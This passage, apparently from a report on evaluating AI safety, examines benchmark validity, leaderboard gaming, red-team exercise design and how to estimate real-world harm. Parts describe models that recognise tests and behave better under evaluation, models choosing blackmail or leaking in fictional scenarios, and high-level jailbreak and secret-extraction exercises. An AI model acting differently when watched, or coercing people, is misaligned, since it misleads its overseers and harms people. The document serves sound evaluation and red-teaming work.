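Wang and colleagues also came close to reporting a relationship that wasn't there. In their first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising safe records, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The early result had an appealing explanation, that training models to avoid harm makes them treat everything as unsafe. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Another correlation, between recognising safe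 records and general knowledge, fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

Even the result for 18 models is unstable, because leaving out one company's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. A claimed link between two benchmarks deserves very little weight if it is based on fewer than ten models, however plausible the explanation.

Agreement between two tests is more informative when there was a reason to expect it. Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to refuse harmful prompts from StrongREJECT when the researchers added well-known tricks for getting round safeguards. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, with a wide 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports treating AgentHarm as a measure of compliance, but not of general safety.

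### Safety or general ability

A safety score can also rise simply because models are getting better overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) warned that developers could present this general improvement as progress on safety.

To see which benchmarks allowed this, Ren and colleagues collected chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between the models, and they treated it as a measure of general ability. They then arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated each safety benchmark's rank correlation with this measure.

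| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
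| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to ability and to the amount of computing used in training. They asked benchmark builders to publish every new safety benchmark's correlation with ability, and developers to stop claiming safety progress based on benchmarks where that correlation is high.

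One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and the right response is that there isn't enough information. In others the text supplies the answer, so they test reading comprehension. Scores on these correlated at 0.77 with ability. BBQ's builders included them for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on them as a safety metric.

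A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability can still measure something relevant to safety. A model that repeats fewer medical myths because it knows more medicine is safer for its users in that respect. But a rising score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that the developer worked on safety, and the problem may shrink without such work. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues accept, because random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

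Later studies with newer models found less consistent results. In Wang and colleagues' results, R-Judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad exam, but the share of safe records recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The records and models were almost the same, so the choice of metric decided whether the benchmark looked like a test of ability. The same team put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among the first 21 models, the more able ones did worse (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation was much weaker among 40 models (−0.16), but the data are also compatible with no change.

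*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone agents are to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. It measured ability by models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Ren and colleagues had classed the same leaderboard as a safety benchmark, under alignment with human preferences. The correlation depends on what a researcher counts as ability and on which models are in the sample. The 2024 figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the recommendation to calculate the correlation afresh for each benchmark still makes sense.

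### What a metric's name leaves out

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 51% on AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for its predecessor. It would be easy to conclude that half of Astra's answers were false. But the rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. The formula is

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

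So it measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. To find the share of all questions that it answered wrongly, a reader needs the accuracy as well:

share of all answers that are wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Suppose Astra's accuracy was 60%, an invented figure. Out of 100 questions, it would answer 60 correctly and about 20 of the other 40 wrongly, and would decline or get partial credit on the rest. It would then be wrong on about 20% of all questions, not 51%. If its accuracy was 80%, it would be wrong on about 10%.

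The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A cautious model might get 50 of 100 questions right, get 20 wrong and decline 30, for a hallucination rate of 40%. A more knowledgeable but bolder model might get 80 right, get 15 wrong and decline 5, for a rate of 75%. The bolder model makes fewer false statements but has nearly twice the hallucination rate. That rate is a fair indication of how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but someone who wants to know how many errors to expect needs the other measure.

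Neither figure applies directly to everyday use. An AI agent wrote the AA-Omniscience questions to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers, and the models had to answer without searching the web.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's own launch announcement had given Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, based on an internal test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI's technical report gave hardly any details of this test, not even the number of items. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gap between 4.2% and 51% comes from easier questions and how much from a different formula.

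A score presented as a model's can also measure a different part of the product. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of responses to prompts that raise legal and regulatory risks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores. Those scores came entirely from filters on the developer interface, which blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Models that the researchers could score on their own behaviour got between 0.17 and 0.89. The filters benefit anyone who uses that interface, but the perfect scores don't show how either model would behave in a product without those filters.

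### Leaked and worn-out items

All the problems so far can arise even when everyone is honest and nobody is trying to raise a score. But developers do try, because high scores bring customers and publicity, and some ways to raise a score don't improve the model.

The simplest way for a model to score well without the ability being tested is to have seen the questions in training. A developer that trains on large parts of the web may not notice this contamination. An evaluator can look for it by comparing scores on published questions with scores on similar private ones. Artificial Analysis made this comparison for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* across 86 models in October 2026. On a scale from −100 to 100, the models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991). If the two sets of questions are equally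 difficult, this is good evidence that publishing questions hadn't inflated any model's score.

Keeping items private is the standard remedy, but it prevents outsiders from spotting wrong reference answers or ambiguous questions, and readers have to trust the evaluator's description of the questions. Publishing a representative sample, as Artificial Analysis does, restores some openness. Private questions can also leak, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers requires sending the questions there. The developer can promise not to train on them, but outsiders would struggle to check.

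The other remedy is to keep replacing the test items, which also helps with saturation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay difficult for years now last only months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to favour human experts over AI, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

*AIR-BENCH Live* generates new prompts as governments and standards bodies publish new rules. The update it describes draws on 31 clauses, 17 of them American and 6 Chinese, and this mix shapes which harms the benchmark covers. AI agents do most of the writing, with far less human review than the original version had, which keeps the cost down but makes bad prompts more likely.

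Replacing items also makes scores harder to compare over time. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell, although none of the models had changed. The company publishes old and new scores side by side, so readers can see the effect of the new question set. An evaluator who tests only new models on the new items cannot tell whether models have improved.

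### Private trial runs

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor asks two anonymous models a question and votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Since visitors keep asking new questions, contamination should be less of a problem than with a fixed set of questions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. A company that does this can publish only its best result.

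This raises scores even if the variants are identical, because every rating depends partly on luck. If 27 identical models each get a rating with a margin of error of 20 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues showed this on a small scale by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy got 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

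LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error on those two ratings overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks the better of two results is exploiting that kind of noise.

The serious disagreement is about the size of the advantage from testing multiple variants. Singh and colleagues give two figures from simulations, about 50 points from testing 20 variants and about 100 points from testing 10. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. Itestimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expected it to disappear as new votes came in.

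LMArena's estimate is more believable as a measure of luck alone, because the simulation also allows some variants to be better than others, and releasing the best one isn't deceptive. Still, 11 points can matter. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, only 9 points separated first-place Anthropic (1,503) from third-place Google (1,494), with xAI between them at 1,495. Neither side of this argument is neutral, since LMArena was defending its product and many of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

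New votes remove the luck, but they don't help if the company has tuned a variant to please voters. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it had tested there was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied inflating its results, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" them.

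Training on the leaderboard's own data may also raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's additional training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by an AI, so the gain on the live leaderboard could be quite different.

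The rules have improved since then. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a privately tested model has a preliminary score until it collects enough votes after release. If a company gets a rating for a model just before making it public, it must confirm in writing that the rated and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Companies can still test multiple variants privately and receive the conversations.

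A reader can therefore see that a score is preliminary but not how many attempts it took. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score, including those of abandoned variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once (they suggest three). This would make the leaderboard more open, but companies would have to reveal results for products they never release. Some would probably do more of their testing elsewhere, where nobody else learns from it.

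### Settings that change between releases

A developer can also raise a score by changing how it runs the test. OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Forlini compared copies of the page archived over the following day. On the page, the score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a difficult mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's listed hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. An older OpenAI model's listed score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI later said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

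OpenAI said it had made fixes to make the figures its best estimates, and that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version, software and run. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, which suggests OpenAI wasn't only looking for flattering numbers. But a few points of noise can't explain why a rival's score dropped by almost ten points and then regained half of that.

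The largest difference came from the harness, the software around the model. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, another of the benchmarks, found that Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. Both figures are accurate for their conditions, but a comparison between the 99.9% and another model's score on the standard harness would mostly reflect the difference in harnesses.

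Readers can look for this by checking footnotes and archived pages, and by asking whether every model in a chart had the same tools and effort level. OpenAI said in an easily missed footnote that its scores were the maximum at any effort level.

The remedy is to set the protocol in advance and record any later changes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists, for each test in its main index, the number of questions and repeats, the scoring method, the tools allowed and whether the questions are private. On 12 October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explained that an AI judge would replace simple rules for detecting agents' failed commands, because the rules had counted some correct tests as failures and missed some real failures.

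Publishing a protocol in this much detail also shows developers what to tune their models for. An evaluator can guard against that by keeping some details secret, but then other people can't repeat the test. A fixed harness may also understate what a new model could do with better tools. For developers' own announcements, Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI makes a more modest proposal that a company revising a score should say what changed in the test.

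### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Suppose it recognises 80% of the items in a safety benchmark and behaves perfectly on those, but fails on 10% of the others. The measured failure rate will be 2%. If real requests never look like tests, the true rate is 10%. More generally, if the model recognises a share r of the items and fails on a share f of the requests it doesn't recognise, the measured rate is f(1 − r). Adding more items of the same kind reduces the random error in this measurement but doesn't correct the bias.

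The most direct sign that a model recognises a test is a mention of it in the model's written reasoning, when the evaluator can read that reasoning. OpenAI's o3, for example, began to mention tests much more often during one stage of its training. But a model may recognise a test without writing about it, so the absence of any mention proves little. Evaluators can also put the same request in an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

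Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a model might also treat an artificial scenario as harmless fiction. In Wang and colleagues' scenarios, Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%. The scores alone don't show whether o3-mini was restrained or noticed the set-up, or whether Mistral Large is dangerous or was playing along with a story. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the scores predict harm in real use.

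Evaluators can make a model less likely to recognize a test by removing artificial details and basing items on real conversations, or by simulating a product's normal use. They also have reason to keep the items private, since later models could learn what a test looks like from published items in their training data. But outsiders then can't judge whether the items are realistic enough to serve their purpose. Real conversations also contain personal information that the evaluator may have no right to publish. Letting a second independent evaluator inspect the items would help with both problems.

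An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning should also report two failure rates, one for replies where the model mentions that it may be being tested and one for replies where it doesn't. A large gap suggests that the overall score is too favourable. The second rate is usually the better guide to ordinary use, but it will still be too low if the model recognises some tests without mentioning them.

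## Running a red-team exercise and reading the result

A red team's findings depend heavily on the testers' skill, so two exercises on the same system can produce very different results. An organiser can't remove that dependence, but can hold most other conditions constant and record them.

### From scope to retest

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought together more than 80 testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to test whether AI apps would leak secrets. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes the set-up in detail.

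The scope of a red-team exercise has to specify the system being tested, the failure testers are looking for, and the methods they may not use. IMDA used seven simulated apps, each holding a secret code, and offered each app in English and a regional language. Testers proved a leak by submitting the code. Every tester had a different code, so nobody could score with someone else's. The rules also banned brute-force guessing, flooding an app with traffic, and working together.

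In a pilot by the American standards agency NIST (2025), red-teamers tried to make a chatbot reveal television spoilers, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. Organisers can invite strangers to such a test and publish the results without helping criminals. However, a chatbot that reveals spoilers may still protect dangerous information well, because developers put far more work into that. NIST also counted it as a failure when the chatbot withheld permitted information, so a chatbot couldn't do well by refusing everything.

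IMDA recruited testers by asking a partner institute in each country to nominate five people who spoke both English and the regional language. The testers included linguists and sociologists as well as security specialists, and they practised on a sample app beforehand. Testers also need written permission, since ordinary terms of service often forbid red-teaming.

An organiser should fix the time and either cap the attempts or count them. IMDA's testers, for example, had three hours. NIST asked its red-teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, but people lose count, so a system log is more reliable. As with a benchmark run, the log should be complete. It should include failed attempts, because nobody can calculate a success rate without them.

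Someone then has to check whether each failure repeats. In the Singapore exercise, the same question in Khmer extracted the code from an app in one case but not in another, although only the code had changed. IMDA suspects that the unusual string of characters caused the difference, but it could also have been chance. Replaying each version 20 times, in a fresh session each time, would help tell these explanations apart. A failure that appears in only 1 of 20 replays is still real, but the report should give that number.

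It is easy to tell whether an attack has extracted a secret code, but most harms require human judgement, and people disagree even about trivial ones. NIST's reviewers made 741 judgements on whether a chatbot had broken its rules about spoilers, recipes or travel advice. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't decide the other 111 times.

The severity of a flaw depends on how bad the harm would be, how many people it could affect, and how much skill it takes to cause. An app that reveals another customer's medical records in answer to an ordinary question has a much more serious flaw than one that tells a rude joke after an expert has spent three hours trying to get it to.

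The organiser should first report serious failures to the developer privately, with a date for publication, because the saved conversation may give an attacker working instructions. Someone also has to settle disputes about what counts as a failure. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. *To Err is AI* (2024) explains that a panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged their reports and awarded cash bounties. Such a panel knows the model well but is judging its own work, so an outside member would make its rejections more credible.

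After the developer makes a fix, IMDA recommends that testers rerun the original prompt along with variants of it, since a filter may block one wording and miss another. It also recommends checking that the fix hasn't caused new failures. This check should include some legitimate requests, in case the app now refuses those too.

### What different testers find

Security specialists are good at getting a system to do something its owner has forbidden, but they may overlook failures in which the system follows all its rules. At a 2025 workshop for people who work on online safety, a participant played someone with depression and asked a chatbot for the tallest buildings in New York City, and the chatbot listed them. A clinician would immediately notice the suicide risk in that exchange, but someone checking for forbidden content might miss it. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond*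 (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) reports that the models consistently refused openly harmful requests but struggled when the danger depended on context.

People from the affected community bring knowledge that a specialist may lack. When participants in the same workshop switched from English to Spanish, models that had kept to appropriate boundaries began offering explicit, unsolicited advice on infidelity. In Singapore, testers found that colloquial Malay was more effective than formal Malay translated from English, so a team working from translations would have missed some of the leaks. Vietnamese testers' successful approach did not produce comparable results on apps in other languages, such as Malay. A developer therefore can't test one regional language and assume the rest will behave the same way.

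Local politics also affects which tests people think of. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a tester from Oklahoma who used the 2023 DEF CON event to see how chatbots would help Oklahoma students with conflicts over the teaching of history, after a new state law on the subject. A security team in San Francisco would be unlikely to think of that test.

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, cite three common criticisms of in-house teams: they may know too much about the system they are testing, they tend to use the company's own list of harms, and their members are often too alike. Several of these researchers work for Humane Intelligence, which organises public exercises, but the criticisms are plausible and the examples above support the last two.

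In automated red-teaming, a program writes an attack, scores the reply and uses the score to write a better attack. It can try far more variations than a person can, so it is well suited to measuring how well a known safeguard resists attack. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary test in which one such tool raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Methods that worked on one system were often less effective on others. The program also finds only the failures its scorer can detect, and few automatic scorers would flag a reply that is harmful only in context, such as a list of tall buildings given to someone who may be suicidal.

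Red-teamers of any kind can also find fewer problems than a simple checklist. NIST tested a meal-planning app in three ways and published example risk scores, with 10 the worst. The app scored 6.3 on a short fixed list of prompts, several about allergies and other dietary needs, but only 3.4 with red-teamers and 2.8 with ordinary users. The scores combine different kinds of evidence, and the last two include users' own impressions, so the comparison is rough. It is still a good reason to run a benchmark before paying for a red team.

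### What public exercises have found

The best-known public exercise took place at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, each participant had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model from one of eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The 21 challenges ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to invent a law.

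The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of those conversations as successes, and graders accepted 2,702, or 42% of submissions. (The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts.) The accepted submissions amount to 15% of all conversations. If participants sent about half of the 164,208 messages exchanged, they also amount to about one for every 30 messages participants sent, or 3%. The success rate for the same event therefore depends on whether it is calculated per submission, conversation or message.

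The number of failures found on a topic also depends on how much people tested it. The credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations, while the challenge about false information on citizens' rights attracted 275. Points and prizes can further distort what people test. In Singapore, a challenge was worth fewer points once other people had solved it, which rewarded speed over thoroughness.

The main result of the 2023 event, as ITPro Today summarised it, was that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) excerpts the organisers' report, which adds that the most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. This second finding is more worrying because it means people who intend no harm can cause the same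 failures by accident.

Humane Intelligence later worked with governments. In autumn 2024 it enrolled 457 people in NIST's pilot, which was open to any adult living in the United States, and chose the red team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. This sensibly combines the breadth of a public event with the skill of a smaller team. The same year, Humane Intelligence helped IMDA run an exercise on stereotypes, in which experts on language and culture from nine Asian countries produced over 1,000 successful prompts, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*.

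In spring 2025, AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger exercise, inviting the public to attack 22 models acting as agents. Gray Swan (2025) reports 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts over a month, and $171,800 in prizes. CAISI, which helped analyse a later competition to attack 13 frontier models, argues that human attackers give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real adversaries.

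### Why the number of attempts matters

Gray Swan's figures show that the public broke the models 62,000 times, an attack success rate of 3.4%. Either number is of little use alone, because a developer could truthfully report only that the models resisted more than 96% of attacks, and a critic only the 62,000 successes.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of success on another. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

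P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A red team that made 20 attempts on this system would find nothing 82% of the time. One team could therefore report no successful attacks in 20 attempts while another reports 20 in 2,000 attempts on the same system.

The formula stops working when attackers learn. If an attacker improves her prompts as quickly as the automated tool that went from 8% to 78%, her later attempts are far more likely to succeed than her first. Testers who share tips also raise one another's chances. A developer that notices an attack and blocks the account lowers the attacker's chances.

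Repeating the same prompt can also break the independence between attempts. If one wording in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1%. Someone who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries all 100 wordings is certain to succeed.

Averaging over different systems causes a similar error. If one model never fails and another fails on 2% of attempts, the average is again 1%. But a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success against the second model and no chance against the first. Gray Swan's 3.4% covers 22 models and 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, so a buyer can't tell from it how often any one model would fail.

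A striking comparison can be based on very few attempts. IMDA reports that a tester extracted a code on the first try in Khmer but needed 58 attempts in English. The single Khmer success is compatible with almost any success rate above a few percent. IMDA's two accounts also differ. The full report says the tester used the same question in both languages, while the earlier *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) says the English success needed a more elaborate argument.

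The totals are better evidence. IMDA sorted the attacks into four kinds and calculated how often each worked. Two kinds worked more often in regional languages than in English (53% vs. 22%, and 59% vs. 48%), one worked about equally often, and the one that relied on social and cultural cues worked less often (26% vs. 38%). This supports IMDA's view that English safeguards don't carry over reliably to other languages, but not that every attack is easier in another language. The rates shouldn't be applied to real products, because a tester extracted instructions telling one of the simulated apps that security was not a concern and that it could trust the user completely.

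Reports should also specify whether an attempt is one message or a whole conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared the two in *Proprietary Problems* (2026). The difference between a model's attack success rates for single messages and longer conversations ranged from about 35 percentage points in one direction to 55 in the other, so a reader can't estimate one rate from the other.

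Red-teamers can also measure what an attack would cost. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI launched a ranking, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from each of four leading models with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A cost is easier to act on than a percentage, because a security team can compare it with what a plausible attacker could afford. But the cost may fall quickly once somebody publishes a better attack method.

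### AILuminate with and without an attack

A benchmark can include adversarial prompts, which allows a fairer comparison between systems than an open contest does. The most prominent example is AILuminate, which MLCommons, an industry consortium, produced with the nonprofit AI Verify Foundation. Staff of NVIDIA, Meta, Google and Intel co-wrote the AILuminate paper (Ghosh et al.), and companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included. AILuminate is therefore less independent than a test by a body with no developers among its members, although its working group was open to anyone.

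The main test covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Several AI models score the replies together, and MLCommons keeps their exact method secret so that developers can't tune their systems to it.

Most grades are relative to a reference score. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. The middle column below gives the rules from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, and the last column gives the thresholds on the charts in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which tests resistance to attempts to get round safeguards.

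| Grade | Violating replies, compared with the reference | Share of replies that violate the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit, whatever the reference | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 46.3% |

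These thresholds imply that the reference gave violating replies about 15.4% of the time. A system could therefore break the rules on more than one prompt in five and still be graded "Good". The true share of violating replies is probably lower, because the scorer is designed to err towards calling replies unsafe, but few people who saw only the grade would guess that it allows so many violations.

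Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reported that several frontier models received "Good" or "Very Good" grades in normal use, and that safety fell under adversarial prompts for every model tested. The "normal use" prompts come from an imagined user with malicious or vulnerable intent but no special skill at getting round safeguards, so the grade doesn't measure how a chatbot handles everyday requests.

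MLCommons tested 39 systems for the comparison and reports that all of them scored worse under attack than in the ordinary test. Four kept their grade, 29 dropped one grade, and six dropped two, five of those from Good to Poor. No system was graded above Good under attack. The attacks were already publicly known, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper*. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who adapted her methods to one system would succeed much more often than the main test suggests.

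The direction of this result is convincing, since it was the same for all 39 systems. A single system's grade is less reliable, because the scorer's errors can make several grades plausible. MLCommons also withheld the names of the 39 systems, so a buyer can't find out which ones fell to Poor. Its ordinary results do name systems, but these include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024 and are of little help in judging the models people use now.

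### Is it for show?

A company can host a red-teaming event, announce how many people came, and change nothing. Weedon and colleagues, who run such exercises themselves, ask whether organisers use them to reduce risk or "just to check a box". Publicity can also overstate what an exercise produced. The 2023 organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, put the turnout in its title and rounded up the number of messages. The data from that event didn't identify which developer's model had produced each reply. This anonymity may persuade companies to take part, but it also prevents customers and regulators from asking a particular company about a particular failure.

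*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. It makes the deeper criticism that companies invite the public to test systems only after building them and deciding what they are for and whose idea of harm counts. Volunteers can show that a companion chatbot responds badly to a grieving teenager, but nobody has asked them whether it should be sold to teenagers. The report also objects that most AI red-teaming consists of typing prompts, whereas military and security red teams also examine the people and routines around a system.

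Both complaints are fair, and better prompts won't resolve them. They are reasons to involve the public earlier and to examine the company as well as the model, but weaker reasons to stop testing finished products, because people use those products whether or not anyone consulted them during design. The results can also influence later work. Kennedy and colleagues say Singapore's 2024 exercise produced data for building new benchmarks, and Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues value public events as a way for people to learn how these systems fail.

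Red-teaming also can't prove that a system is safe, because the next attack may work even if all the previous ones failed. Ghosh and colleagues accept that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety". A company that advertises a clean red-team result as proof of safety is misusing it.

A confirmed failure is much stronger evidence. If a company tells schools that its chatbot never gives advice on self-harm, one repeatable conversation in which it does so refutes the claim, however many attempts it took to find. The 2024 DEF CON event applied this principle by awarding bounties to participants who showed that OLMo's public documentation needed to say more about the model's purpose, capabilities or hazards, which gave the developer a specific statement to correct.

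## Estimating real-world harm from test results

A confirmed failure can refute a company's safety claim, but it can't tell a regulator or a hospital how many people the company's chatbot is likely to hurt. To estimate that, an evaluator has to multiply five quantities:

expected harm = number of uses × share of uses that raise the risk × failure rate × chance that a failure injures someone × severity

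Suppose people have 10 million conversations a month with a chatbot, and in one of every 2,000 the user is thinking about self-harm. That makes 5,000 conversations. If the chatbot handles 2% of them badly, it fails 100 times a month. If one failure in 50 leads to an injury that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the expected result is two extra injuries a month. The total harm also depends on how severe those injuries are, since they could be anything from minor to fatal.

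A benchmark provides only the failure rate, so the evaluator has to look elsewhere for the rest.

| Quantity | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of uses | Company records, surveys of users |
| Share that raise the risk | Logs of real conversations, public collections of chats |
| Failure rate | Benchmarks |
| Chance that a failure injures someone | Trials with people, records of incidents after release |
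| Severity | Medical, legal or financial data on injuries and losses |

The least certain inputs determine how precise the estimate is. In the example, if the share of conversations about self-harm and the chance of injury could each be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 18 injuries a month. Running another thousand benchmark items would hardly narrow that range.

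The failure rate also has to come from requests like the ones people really make, rather than from a red team's attacks.

### How often the risk comes up

A model can refuse harmful requests of two kinds about equally often and still expose users to one kind far more, because people ask for it more. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence here is the share of real requests that fall into a category. Yu and colleagues took Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and estimated prevalence from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. For self-harm, the refusal rate is 0.978 and the prevalence is 0.0005, so the exposure is (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

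| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Exposure | Per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 |
| Hate | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 150 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 9.0 × 10⁻³ | 900 |

The last two exposures differ from those in the paper's main table, which gives 1.15 × 10⁻² for violence and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. Those figures don't follow from the formula and the numbers printed beside them. The paper's appendix lists the two refusal rates in reverse, and with those rates the formula gives 1.2 × 10⁻³ for violence and 1.15 × 10⁻² for sexual content. The last two rows of the main table are probably mixed up. In either version, the exposure for sexual content is roughly 800 to 1,000 times that for self-harm.

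Most of this difference comes from what people ask for. The highest prevalence in the table is about 119 times the lowest, while the highest failure rate is about nine times the lowest.

The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark items in the same category. That may be wrong, because benchmark builders write their items to be clearly harmful, while some real requests about sex or violence may deserve an answer. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, so the figures illustrate the method but don't show how current models behave.

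Exposure to bad replies also doesn't measure how much harm they cause. Bad replies about self-harm would still cause more total harm than bad replies about sex if each one did more than about 1,000 times as much damage, which is quite possible because a bad reply about self-harm can lead to a death.

Yu and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders either choose items in proportion to real use or publish exposures alongside refusal rates. The second option seems better because, if self-harm accounts for 0.05% of requests, a proportional benchmark of 10,000 items would contain five about self-harm, too few to measure how well a model handles it.

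### How bad each failure is

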